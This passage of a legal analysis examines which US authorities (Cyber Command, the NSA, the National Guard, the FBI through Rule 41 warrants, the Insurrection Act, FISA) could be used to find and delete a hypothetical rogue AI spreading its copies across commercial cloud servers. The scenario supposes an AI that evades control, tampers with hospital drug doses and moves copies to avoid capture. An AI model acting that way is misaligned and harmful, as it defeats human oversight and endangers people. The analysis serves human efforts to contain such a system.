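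The Pentagon has approved at least one cyber request of this kind. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of the Memorandums* (2021), Homeland Security asked for help with cyber incident response during the 2018 elections. Defense officials wrote a plan setting out the military's responsibilities and reviewed the operation afterward. This shows that the process can work when the agencies know the date of a possible emergency months in advance, but it is weaker evidence about an incident that begins without warning.

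The same audit found that the two departments had left some of their cooperation vague. In October 2018, their secretaries signed a memorandum on responding to cyber threats that called for an implementation plan with deadlines. The officials in charge never wrote the plan and said they had not meant the memorandum to work like a contract. The auditors warned that this could affect how much help arrived in a real incident, or how quickly. The deputy defense secretary agreed to draft plans where they would not duplicate other work, but the Joint Staff objected that more plans might only cause confusion.

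Congress also required the Pentagon to plan how Cyber Command would support civil authorities, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That requirement concerned cyberattacks by foreign powers, so a plan that met it might not fit an AI that no foreign power sponsors.

Under a 2018 law, the Pentagon could share staff more simply, through a pilot program that let it send up to 50 people to Homeland Security to improve cooperation on cybersecurity. People already working there can help within hours, without a new request for each incident. But 50 people would not be enough for a large outbreak, and their role would be mainly technical help.

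### What an approved request can't do

Approving a request doesn't expand the requesting agency's powers or give them to the military. CISA can ask Cyber Command to help the provider, but CISA has no general power to break into a private company's servers, so it can't give Cyber Command that power. The FBI can obtain a warrant, but a warrant doesn't by itself lift the restrictions on soldiers taking part in a search.

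The safest arrangement would probably be for the military to supply analysis and tools and for the provider to use them. A Cyber Command analyst could study a sample of the AI that the provider had lawfully handed over, work out how it creates new accounts, and write a program to find the remaining copies. The provider's own engineer would then run the program and delete what it found. Although the analyst would have done the hardest part, the provider would be acting on its own machines under its own rights. This is an inference from the general rules, since no public guidance describes such a division of labor for AI.

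That arrangement no longer works if the provider has lost control of its systems, because its engineer may be unable to delete anything. The military might then have to act on the machines itself. A request for assistance could bring in the right team, but the government would still need another legal basis for the deletion.

### When there is no time to ask the Pentagon

Under the "immediate response authority" in Directive 3025.18, a military commander, or a civilian official in charge of Defense Department resources, may act on a civil authority's request without higher approval. Conditions must be "imminently serious", there must be no time to get approval, and the aim must be to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. The civilian agency can ask by telephone and send the written request later. The commander shouldn't delay help just because the agency can't promise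 to pay.

The rule suits fires and floods. If a dam fails near an Army base, the mayor can call the base commander, who can send trucks within minutes. The directive also tells commanders to consider how far from the base their people may go, which makes little sense for a cyber operator who can reach a server in Oregon from a desk in Maryland.

This authority is narrower for cyber incidents. Davis and Biller explain that outside the military's own networks, commanders may use it only if the lead federal agency for the threat or asset response asks them to. For a rogue AI, that means the FBI or CISA. A mayor or a hospital with failing equipment could not make the request. This restriction appears to come from the same 2017 memorandum, so it may have lapsed. If it has, the general rule would let any civil authority ask.

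Suppose an AI is changing drug doses at a hospital chain, and CISA calls Cyber Command for help. Rudd could probably send a team at once to help the hospitals isolate their equipment. He would have to report the operation immediately to the military's national operations center and reassess within 72 hours of the request whether the military was still needed. He would also have to stop as soon as civilian agencies could handle the problem or a superior told him to.

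The authority does not permit actions that would subject civilians to military power that is "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory". This closely follows one of the tests that courts developed after Wounded Knee. Helping a hospital that wants help is not compulsory, but shutting down a paying customer's server over the customer's objection might be, even if the AI was running on it. The authority lets the military act without waiting for approval, but it doesn't permit anything the defense secretary could not have approved.

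### Could a rogue AI be a disaster?

The Stafford Act is the main law under which the federal government helps states after disasters. It lets the President declare either an emergency or a major disaster, and a rogue AI would fit the definition of an emergency much better.

A "major disaster" means a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". An AI that stole money or shut down payment systems would not meet this definition, but one that caused a flood by opening a dam's gates or an explosion at a chemical plant might. The declaration would cover the physical damage but do little to help anyone find copies of the AI.

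An "emergency" is much broader. It means any occasion when the president determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or reduce the threat of a catastrophe. The definition doesn't exclude emergencies caused by software, so an AI cutting off electricity across Virginia could easily qualify. However, no president appears to have declared a Stafford Act emergency over a cyberattack alone.

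A governor normally has to ask for the declaration and show that the state has activated its own response plan and can't handle the emergency alone. The president can act without a governor's request if the emergency is primarily a federal responsibility, as President Trump did in March 2020 when he declared a nationwide emergency over COVID-19. A president could reasonably do the same if a rogue AI were spreading through cloud providers in several states.

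A declaration would release federal money and let the president direct federal agencies, including the Defense Department, to support the states. But the Act refers to the authorities and resources that agencies already have under federal law. The president could use a declaration to send Cyber Command specialists to help a state restore its power grid or emergency call centers. The declaration would not let them enter a private server that they could not already lawfully enter.

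### Borrowing the NSA's experts

Directive 3025.18 does not apply to help from the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, so the NSA's help falls mainly under section 2.6 of Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's intelligence rules. Section 2.6 lets an intelligence agency provide specialized equipment, technical knowledge or expert personnel to any federal department or agency, and to local police when lives are in danger.

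The order requires the general counsel of the NSA or of the Defense Department to approve the use of expert personnel in each case, but does not require that approval for equipment or technical knowledge alone. An NSA analyst who explains to the FBI how the AI hides its traffic therefore faces fewer legal requirements than one who spends a week in an FBI office helping to find the AI.

The NSA can also take part in law enforcement work against foreign spies, international terrorists and international drug traffickers, unless another law forbids it. A rogue AI without a sponsor fits none of these categories. A final clause permits "any other assistance" that the law does not preclude, but every other legal limit still applies, including FISA and the agency's own restrictions on searches.

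Section 2.6 fits the standard case better than most of the rules on intelligence, because the work serves the purpose of the agency being helped. The FBI can investigate a computer crime without evidence that a foreign power is involved, and the NSA may give it technical advice for that investigation. If the FBI has a warrant, it can ask NSA experts to build or explain a tool for carrying out the warrant. But the NSA can't use the arrangement to start collecting intelligence for itself.

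The NSA has given this kind of help before. After hackers broke into Sony Pictures in November 2014, the agency's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said it had contributed technical expertise to the FBI's investigation. The government blamed North Korea, so this case doesn't show how the NSA would treat one with no foreign suspect.

Some cooperation does not need a special request. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the NSA has a formal process for exchanging signs of malicious activity with Homeland Security and Cyber Command. A 2015 agreement also called for an NSA support group inside Homeland Security. If an NSA analyst recognized a rogue AI's traffic, the NSA could share that information with CISA through an existing channel, subject to the rules on Americans' data.

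### Working inside a company's network by invitation

A company can invite the military or the NSA to help without giving up control of its network. The most common form of help is consultation. Pentagon policy 16-002 lets parts of the Defense Department consult with utilities, owners of critical infrastructure and other private organizations. The consultation must serve a purpose such as protecting military networks, improving the military's awareness of threats or coordinating cybersecurity across the government. A provider that hosts Pentagon systems could easily meet that condition.

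In early 2010, after hackers in China broke into its systems, Google reportedly asked the NSA to help it understand the attack and improve its defenses. According to press accounts, the arrangement would not have given the agency access to users' searches or email. The NSA refused to confirm or deny any relationship, and a federal appeals court upheld that refusal in 2012. The episode suggests that a large technology company can ask the agency directly for advice, but almost nothing about the terms is public.

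Sending a team into the network is a bigger step. Cyber Command has "protection teams" that specialize in finding intruders and strengthening defenses. The 2015 agreement with Homeland Security told the command to work out how those teams would operate outside military networks during a domestic incident. Their methods would work well in a commercial cloud, and the command already needs the owner's invitation for its missions on partner countries' networks.

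An invitation gives the team access, but the team still needs a lawful mission, which would usually come from an approved request by CISA or the FBI. If the AI had entered Pentagon systems on the same cloud, the military could instead say that it was defending its own network. It would then need no civilian request to work on its own systems, but it would still need permission to follow the AI into another customer's account.

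The provider can also set conditions. It might let the team read security logs but not customer files, or require its own staff to approve every command. Written terms would protect both sides if something went wrong. Negotiating them during an incident would take up hours needed for the response.

### The National Guard

A governor can get help faster from the state's own National Guard, the part-time military force that serves both the state and the federal government. Many Guard members who work on cyber defense have civilian jobs in technology, and some states have used them repeatedly.

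Colorado brought in its National Guard after ransomware disabled the state transportation department's computers in February 2018. In July 2019 Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after attacks on several school districts, and the Guard joined the response. In July 2025 Minnesota's governor activated Guard cyber specialists to help the city of Saint Paul with a cyberattack that its own staff and contractors could not manage. In each case the victims were public bodies that wanted help, and the Guard's main job was to contain the damage and restore services.

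The legal position of Guard members depends on who controls them. On "state active duty", the governor commands them and the state pays. Davis and Biller write that Pentagon rules generally do not apply to this duty unless the unit uses federal money or equipment. Under Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the governor still commands but the federal government pays. The defense secretary can approve this arrangement to meet a request for assistance if the governor agrees. If the president calls the Guard into federal service, its members have the same chain of command and restrictions as other federal troops.

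A large advantage of state control is that the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind Guard members while the governor commands them. If state law allows it, a Virginia Guard team could work with the state police in ways a Cyber Command team could not. But the team would still need the provider's permission or a court order to enter the AI's accounts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for government hacking covers state law enforcement agencies, and it is not clear that a Guard unit counts as one.

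Davis and Biller explain that Guard members on state active duty also may not use Pentagon networks, tools or techniques classified above the Secret level. A specialist who trains with Cyber Command's software one weekend a month might have only commercial products to use against a rogue AI. The Pentagon made a limited exception to its rules in October 2018, when it gave the Guard access to classified information to support election security.

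A governor's authority also ends at the state line, while a cloud account can move from Virginia to Oregon in seconds. States can lend Guard members to each other under a mutual aid agreement, but the team's orders would still have to come from state governments, whose power is limited to their own territory. The Guard could help a Virginia hospital recover or work beside a provider's engineers at a Virginia data center, but it could not lead the pursuit of forty copies of the AI across the country.

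## Could the president set the limits aside in an emergency?

The president could set aside some of the limits, but not all. A president can quickly rewrite executive orders and Pentagon rules, and use the exceptions Congress wrote into the ban on military law enforcement. The Fourth Amendment and FISA would still apply. Most of the emergency powers depend on a rebellion, a riot or a war, and Congress wrote them with human opponents in mind, so it is doubtful that a rogue AI with no human or foreign sponsor would trigger them. Applying these powers to software is an inference from their wording, which is settled law.

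Declaring a national emergency would not by itself change much, because a declaration makes only particular powers available and does not suspend other statutes. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that become available when the president declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president has broad discretion to do so, and some of the powers are drastic, such as freezing Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

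### The Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act is the broadest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2023), lets the president use the armed forces inside the country when a state asks for help against an insurrection (section 251) and, in some other situations, without a state's consent (sections 252 and 253).

Section 252 applies when "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" make it impracticable to enforce federal law in a state through ordinary court proceedings. Section 253 covers any "insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that obstructs federal law. It also applies if the disorder deprives people of a constitutional right that the state cannot or will not protect. (Domestic violence here means violence within a state, such as a riot.)

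The Insurrection Act's terms are very broad. Reason (2026) argues that they might allow a deployment in response to nearly any domestic disorder, and quotes a 2024 warning from the American Law Institute about the Act's "vague triggers". But *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026) argues that the drafting history puts substantial limits on even the broadest trigger.

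The word in section 252 that most helps the government is "obstructions", because an obstruction can be a thing. If the forty copies in Virginia disabled the federal courts' filing system, they would be obstructing the law in the ordinary sense of the word. But section 252 also requires that ordinary court proceedings no longer work, and in the standard case an FBI agent can still get a warrant and take it to the provider. The government's argument would be stronger if the AI controlled the provider's systems and moved between accounts faster than judges could sign warrants.

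The Act may also require that the opposition to federal law be forcible. The 1861 law behind section 252 referred to places where federal law "may be forcibly opposed". Congress dropped that phrase in 1956 as unnecessary, which suggests it did not intend to change the meaning. An AI that tampered with hospital equipment might be using force, but one that quietly stole computing time would not.

"Combination" is a weaker basis. Forty copies of the AI working together are a combination in the everyday sense, but the words around it, such as "assemblages" and "conspiracy", describe people, and a court would probably read "combination" the same way. The government would have a much easier case if the AI had recruited people to rent servers or move money for it, because those people could be an unlawful combination using the copies.

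Section 253 does not require the courts to have stopped working, but breaking a law is not enough to trigger it, because that alone does not obstruct the law's enforcement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *October 23, 2001 OLC Opinion Addressing the Domestic Use of Military Force* (2008) described the executive branch's longstanding view that using troops for law enforcement under the Act requires "an actual obstruction" of federal law or a breakdown in a state's ability to protect federal rights. An AI that stole passwords would not meet that standard. One that shut down a state's voting systems on election day might, because the state would be unable to protect the right to vote.

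In October 2006 Congress widened section 253 of the Insurrection Act to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks, under the heading "Major public emergencies". That version would have fit a rogue AI better, but Congress restored the older wording in January 2008. The reversal makes it harder to argue that the Act covers any sufficiently serious emergency.

### Ordering software to disperse

Before using troops under the Act, the president must issue a proclamation ordering "the insurgents to disperse and retire peaceably to their abodes within a limited time". President Eisenhower's 1957 proclamation on Little Rock ordered all "persons" obstructing school desegregation to stop and disperse. President Johnson issued similar orders to "persons" involved in the riots in Detroit in 1967 and in Washington, Chicago and Baltimore in 1968.

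The Insurrection Act requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering insurgents to disperse and return to their abodes. A judge could take this as evidence that the Act applies only to people, since a program has no abode and it would be strange to call it an insurgent. The 2006 version also mentioned "those obstructing the enforcement of the laws", but Congress removed those words in 2008. The government would answer that the proclamation is a formality, and that the president could address it to anyone operating or helping the AI.

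The proclamation could also make the operation harder, because it is public and a capable AI could read it and start moving its copies. The Act sets no minimum time for dispersing, and a president might allow only minutes, but even a short warning would give up surprise. If a business's server then went down, the business would also have good reason to suspect the military.

### Would a court overrule the president?

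Courts have traditionally deferred to the president on whether an emergency exists. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the president alone decided whether the danger of invasion justified calling out the militia. Braver's *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (2026) argues that courts must consider how Congress has changed the law since then. Braver would give the president broad deference under only one of the Insurrection Act's four triggers, according to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026).

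A judge would probably accept the president's factual assessment of how much damage copies of a rogue AI could do. Judges are much less likely to let the president decide whether software can be a "combination", because that depends on what the statute means.

If a court accepted the president's invocation of the Insurrection Act, the ban on military law enforcement would no longer prevent Cyber Command from deleting the copies. Section 253 also lets the president use "any other means" and take whatever measures he considers necessary. A government lawyer would cite that language as the authorization missing from Cyber Command's own statutes, and as a defense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That reading is plausible, but the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures would still apply. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) also concludes that the Act does not give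 the president unlimited power.

### *Trump v. Illinois* and the National Guard

Section 12406 of Title 10 lets the president call the National Guard into federal service during an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". President Trump relied on the third ground in October 2025, when he called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect federal personnel and property around Chicago. A district court blocked the move, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that ruling.

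In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused the administration's request by six votes to three on December 23, 2025. The majority concluded that "regular forces" likely means the regular military, not civilian officers. On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws with the military. The majority added that this condition probably applies only where the military could legally execute the laws, situations it called "exceptional" because of the Posse Comitatus Act.

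Goldsmith's *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* (2025) likewise reads the order as requiring the president to show that the regular military is not enough. The ruling was preliminary, and the majority did not decide whether courts can review the president's findings.

Against a rogue AI, section 12406 would therefore mainly give the government extra staff, by letting the president call up Guard cyber specialists. It would not let the government enter a server that Cyber Command could not lawfully enter. To use the section, the president would first need another legal basis for using the regular military, such as the Insurrection Act. He would then have to find that the regular forces could not do the job, perhaps because Cyber Command's teams were already fully occupied.

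In a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, Justice Samuel Alito argued that a president can be "unable" to use the military because the law forbids it, just as a driver with a suspended license is unable to drive to work. On that reading, the Posse Comitatus Act would help justify calling up the Guard. Alito also questioned whether the Act applies to Guard units under federal command, a question the Court has never decided.

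Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but not all of the majority's reasoning. He noted that the order does not address the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed constitutional power to protect federal personnel and property. He warned that the order might lead presidents to use the regular military more than the Guard. Cyber Command's operators come from the regular military, so the order may have made a president more likely to use them.

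### The power to repel attacks

Few lawyers dispute that the president may resist a sudden attack on the country without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon calls military operations of this kind "homeland defense". The Defense Department leads them, so no civilian agency has to request its help. Military doctrine says homeland defense covers external threats and any others that the president designates. A president could designate a rogue AI, but doctrine cannot give the military legal powers beyond those that the Constitution and Congress grant.

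The Justice Department made its broadest known case for using this power at home six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Authority for Use of Military Force To Combat Terrorist Activities*, Yoo and Delahunty (2001) argued that Article II of the Constitution directly authorizes the president to use the military inside the United States against terrorists. Article II gives the president "the executive Power", which they read to include every executive power not assigned elsewhere, including the power to respond to an attack. They also cited Alexander Hamilton's argument that nobody can define in advance all the dangers a government might face.

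Yoo and Delahunty acknowledged that wars are traditionally fought between nations or groups that claim to be nations, and al-Qaeda was neither. But they argued that the scale of its violence took the conflict out of ordinary law enforcement, and that courts had recognized wars against opponents that were not states. They listed possible military actions at home, including shooting down a hijacked airliner and using more powerful electronic surveillance than the police had. They thought the Fourth Amendment would not apply to such operations.

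A government lawyer could use the same reasoning about scale for a rogue AI that was killing large numbers of people. But the opinion concerned "international or foreign terrorists", and its historical examples involved human opponents. It also distinguished September 11, on the basis of scale, from an American's 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. That bombing killed 168 people, and the government treated it as a crime. An AI that was stealing money and computing time would be very far from the situations the opinion addressed.

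The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew much of its support in October 2008. In a new memorandum, it said that the Fourth Amendment is "fully applicable to domestic military operations", although what counts as a reasonable search depends on the circumstances. It also rejected as too general the conclusion that deploying troops against terrorism always serves a military purpose and so falls outside the Posse Comitatus Act. The Obama administration released both documents, along with other secret memos, in March 2009 (UPI, 2009).

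The 2008 memorandum advised caution before relying on any part of the 2001 opinion, but it did not specifically reject the argument that the president may use force at home to repel an attack. The government could therefore still make that argument, though the 2001 opinion is poor support for it. A new opinion defending a strike on servers in Virginia would also have to explain why a search without a warrant was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which would be harder if the FBI could get a warrant in time.

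The president's claimed power to protect federal property and functions would fit some cases better. Soldiers who removed an AI from a federal court's computers could say they were protecting the government's work. In his dissent, Alito cited an 1895 case, *In re Debs*, that recognized federal authority to keep interstate commerce and the mail moving. A lawyer might compare the internet to the railroads in that case. But *Debs* upheld a court order the government had obtained against strikers, so it gives limited support to a military operation that no judge has approved. Judge Breyer's ruling on the Los Angeles deployment also rejected the protective power as an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

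Alito also quoted a statute in which Congress said the Posse Comitatus Act is not a complete barrier when the president must respond to "war, insurrection, or other serious emergency". A rogue AI could easily be a serious emergency. But the provision expresses Congress's view of the president's constitutional obligations and does not create a new power, so the government would still have to prove that the president has the power to act.

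### What a president can change alone

The president can change rules that earlier presidents made. The president could amend Executive Order 12333 to give the NSA a domestic mission, replace the directive that makes civilian agencies lead on cyber incidents, or tell the defense secretary to loosen the Pentagon's rules on helping the police. The secretary could not abolish those rules, because section 275 of Title 10 requires regulations that keep service members out of searches and seizures.

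Amending the order might help the NSA use the Wiretap Act's exception for computer trespassers. The agency cannot easily use it now, mainly because it has no investigation of its own to conduct. If the president gave it one, the agency could argue that it needed only the provider's authorization. That argument might fail, because an executive order may not be enough to give a spy agency a criminal investigator's role, and the exception may not cover software.

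Only Congress can change FISA. The U.S. Code makes FISA and the criminal wiretapping laws the "exclusive means" for conducting electronic surveillance and intercepting domestic communications. Another law can create an exception only if it contains "an express statutory authorization" for one of these activities. Congress added this rule in 2008, after the Bush administration argued that the 2001 authorization to use force against al-Qaeda allowed the NSA to conduct surveillance without warrants.

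The Insurrection Act does not mention surveillance, so invoking it would not satisfy this rule. Its phrase "any other means" is broad, but it does not expressly authorize surveillance. Orpett (2026) similarly argues in *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban* that Congress's specific restrictions on sending troops to election sites apply even when a broader power to deploy them is available.

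FISA's fifteen-day wartime exception applies only after "a declaration of war by the Congress". The U.S. Code's *Authorization during time of war* sets the same rule for physical searches. Both cover only the collection of foreign intelligence information, so even a declared war would not clearly allow surveillance of a domestic AI with no connection to the enemy.

A declaration of war is also very unlikely. Declarations have fallen into disuse since World War II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*. Congress now passes authorizations to use force instead, which do not trigger the fifteen-day rule. It would be odd to declare war on a computer program, and if Congress could meet quickly enough to do so, it could amend FISA instead.

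### Taking over communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president unusual control over communications equipment. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls these powers "sweeping and perhaps troubling". The powers differ for radio and wired equipment.

The president's power over radio is much easier to trigger. Under section 706(c) (47 U.S.C. § 606(c)), the president may close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a "state of public peril" or another national emergency. A serious rogue AI incident would probably qualify. The power might reach cell towers and satellite stations, but it does not fit data centers, which communicate mainly through cables. The provision also covers devices that emit radio waves, as computers do, but only if they could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away.

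Section 706(d) covers wire communications, but only when the president proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The standard case involves no enemy country, so it should not qualify. If investigators found evidence that China was running the copies, a president could more plausibly proclaim a threat of war.

The president could then close "any facility or station for wire communication" or let any government department, including the Defense Department, use and control it. Of the emergency powers considered here, this comes closest to letting the military run part of a commercial network in the United States. A cloud provider could argue that the power covers only a data center's network connections, because the data center mostly stores and processes information.

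The power has other limits. The government must pay the owners fair compensation, and the authority ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends. Controlling a facility is different from reading customers' files, so the Fourth Amendment and FISA would still restrict what the operators could look at.

Closing networks might not work well anyway. Michael Vermeer, who has studied ways to counter a rogue AI, concludes that shutting down the internet would severely disrupt society and probably not fully work, because the network has so many alternative routes. Cutting off one data center would be less damaging, but the provider can usually do that itself.

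### Are there "few remaining obstacles"?

Some experts believe these limits would do little to stop a determined president. Defense One's *Could Trump Deploy US Cyber Command Against Protestors?* (September 2020) argued that a president who can send paratroopers into American cities could also order online attacks on Americans. Jason Healey, who worked on cyber policy in the White House, and Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, developed the argument in *Coming Soon?* (June 2025). They wrote that there were "few remaining obstacles" to offensive military cyber operations against a president's domestic enemies.

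They argue that if the president can lawfully send soldiers to repel an "invasion" or suppress an insurrection, he can send cyber operators for the same purpose. They note that the Pentagon had already confirmed using offensive cyber operations against smugglers at the southern border. They think extending those operations to the smugglers' contacts inside the United States would not be a large step.

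Much of their argument is a prediction about how people would behave. They expect the administration to act first and leave the courts to rule later. General Haugh lost his job in April 2025, and a commander who waited for legal advice could expect the same. The Supreme Court has also given presidents immunity for official acts, but that immunity does not protect officers who carry out a president's orders.

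Healey and Rosenzweig (2025) returned to the subject that November in *Cyber Operations on Domestic Networks Redux*. Some readers had called their first article overdramatic. Since then, the president had sent troops to Los Angeles, Washington and Memphis, and had designated the loose antifascist movement Antifa as a domestic terrorist organization. Healey and Rosenzweig thought these actions made domestic cyber operations much more likely.

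But they also became more cautious about the law. In June they had written that using Title 10 authority or the Insurrection Act would bypass the Posse Comitatus Act. In November they accepted that the Posse Comitatus Act probably still limited cyber operations by regular forces unless the president invoked the Insurrection Act. A month later, *Trump v. Illinois* weakened the legal basis for some of the deployments they had described.

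The emergency powers fit Healey and Rosenzweig's main example, protesters, better than they fit a rogue AI, because protesters can form a combination and can obey an order to disperse. But a president would face much less resistance to attacking a dangerous program than to attacking political opponents. Healey and Rosenzweig hoped that technology companies might refuse to support operations against Americans, but a cloud provider with an AI loose on its servers would probably welcome the help. The practical obstacles could therefore be weakest in a case where the legal authority is also weak.

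### Does FISA apply to Title 10 operations?

FISA's text does not support the June article's most important legal claim, that the law "applies only to intelligence operations conducted under Title 50 authorities". If that were true, Cyber Command could avoid FISA by calling its monitoring a military operation.

FISA's definition of electronic surveillance depends on where and how the government collects a communication and whose communication it is. The definition does not mention Title 10 or Title 50. FISA is in Title 50, but its placement there does not determine who must obey it.

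The criminal penalty is just as broad. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to anyone who intentionally conducts electronic surveillance "under color of law" without authority from FISA, the criminal wiretapping laws or another express statute. "Under color of law" means using official power, and the section makes no exception for the military, so it covers a sergeant at Cyber Command as well as an analyst at the NSA. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum sentence from five years to ten. A president could pardon the operator, but an American whose communications the operator unlawfully collected could still sue and recover at least $10,000.

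A better argument for Healey and Rosenzweig's position concerns the purpose of the surveillance. Congress described the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) as a law to authorize surveillance "to obtain foreign intelligence information". A military lawyer could argue that a team watching an AI in order to delete it is preparing an attack, not gathering foreign intelligence, so FISA does not apply.

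FISA's court orders are available only for foreign intelligence, but its criminal penalty also covers surveillance for other purposes. If a military operation had another purpose, Cyber Command could not get an order from the surveillance court but would still face the penalty. It would need authority from the ordinary wiretapping laws instead.

The claim is partly right about disruption, because FISA regulates acquiring information. An operator who stopped a program without reading anything might not be conducting surveillance. But the operator would usually have to look at the machine first to find the right program. Deleting the program would also raise a separate problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

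The government could still argue that FISA is unconstitutional if it prevents the president from repelling an attack. Healey and Rosenzweig acknowledge that no court has ruled on whether FISA binds military operators fighting an invasion or insurrection inside the country. The argument would be strongest during an armed attack by a foreign state. It would be much weaker against an AI with no sponsor, because the government would be using a disputed power to override a statute that already covers war and allows only fifteen days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declares it.

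## What can the FBI do on US computers that the military cannot?

The FBI can get a warrant to enter thousands of privately owned computers in the United States and delete software from them without asking the owners first. Cyber Command can't, because only prosecutors and federal law enforcement officers may apply for such a warrant. The FBI's deletions also fall more easily within the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for government hacking, which does not mention the armed forces. The FBI has used this power many times against malicious software controlled by people. Its power to do the same to a rogue AI that nobody controls has to be inferred, mainly because a warrant depends on a crime.

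### How a Rule 41 warrant works

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), an agent must show probable cause that the place to be searched contains property connected with a crime. The property can be evidence, something illegally possessed, or something used to commit the crime. Probable cause means a "fair probability", which can be less than an even chance. If the agent shows this, the judge must issue the warrant.

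The rule lets agents "seize or copy" electronic information but does not mention deleting it. The Justice Department treats deletion as a form of seizure. In one affidavit (a sworn statement supporting a warrant application), an FBI agent argued that the government could seize people's routers to prevent further crimes because hackers had turned them into instruments of crime. The agent wrote that the owners' innocence made no difference, citing *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allowed police to search the property of people they did not suspect. Magistrate judges have repeatedly granted these applications, but they hear only the government's side, so no owner is there to argue that deletion goes beyond seizure.

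Until 2016, a magistrate could generally approve searches only within his or her own district, one of 94 in the country. This seriously hampered investigations of botnets, networks of infected computers that a hacker controls remotely. The Justice Department told the judiciary's rules committee in 2013 that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice. According to Caldwell's *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, three years of deliberation followed, with written comments and public testimony.

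The amendment took effect on December 1, 2016. As Coppage explains in *The New Rule 41*, it lets one magistrate approve remote searches outside the magistrate's district in two situations. The first is when someone has hidden the computer's location "through technological means". The second, which the FBI uses against botnets, is covered by Rule 41(b)(6)(B). It applies when agents are investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about damaging computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts. The amendment did not change how much evidence the FBI needs for a search.

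Agents normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but a judge can let them wait if early notice would tip off the hackers.

### Exchange servers, 2021

In early 2021, hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Hafnium, and other hackers soon joined. The hackers left web shells, small programs that let an intruder return and control the server. Many owners removed them, but hundreds of US servers still had them at the end of March.

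A federal court in Houston allowed the FBI to copy and delete one early hacking group's remaining web shells. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the warrant, which identified each web shell by its exact location on a server. Agents could enter the servers for 14 days from about April 9. They opened each web shell with the hackers' passwords, saved a copy as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete the web shell. They had first tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

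The operation was over by April 13. It removed web shells from hundreds of computers, but the FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware. The warrant did not allow agents to copy anything else from the servers or change how they worked.

### The Volt Typhoon routers, 2023

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that has targeted American infrastructure. It hid the origin of its attacks by sending them through old home and small-office routers infected with malware called the KV Botnet. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers, according to the Justice Department's January 31, 2024 announcement, *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

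The FBI found the routers by sending a command that only infected ones would answer. The warrant, again from Texas, let agents delete the malware, block the routers from communicating with the rest of the botnet, and stop the program that hid the hackers' connections. They could also make any remaining malware communicate only with itself.

An owner could undo the FBI's blocking by restarting the router, which would then be open to infection again. This made the operation less intrusive but meant the FBI could not keep the hackers out permanently.

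### PlugX, 2024–2025

PlugX is malware that lets hackers steal files and run commands on Windows computers. Mustang Panda, a group that the FBI says the Chinese government paid, used a version that spread through USB drives. That version contacted a single server for instructions, and French police had gained access to it.

PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could request the computer's IP address and, if it was in the United States, send the command. A federal court in Philadelphia first approved this in August 2024, and the last of nine warrants expired on January 3, 2025. By then, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

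The Exchange warrant listed the machines, but according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the PlugX warrants covered any US computer that contacted the server and answered a request for its address. The FBI could therefore clean a computer that it did not know about when the judge signed the warrant. Agents could not copy the owner's files.

### Operations in 2026

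The FBI carried out a similar operation against Russian military intelligence, which had changed the settings on home and office routers to steal passwords and emails. With a court's approval, agents sent the routers commands that restored the settings and blocked the hackers' way in. The Justice Department announced the operation, called Masquerade, on April 7, 2026. It said the routers were in more than 23 states but did not say how many there were.

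In September, the Justice Department and the FBI announced action against Sality, a long-running Russian botnet used to steal cryptocurrency. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service also took part, according to *Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say* (2026). The service belongs to the Pentagon's inspector general and is staffed by civilian investigators, so its involvement does not show that Cyber Command could have done the same work.

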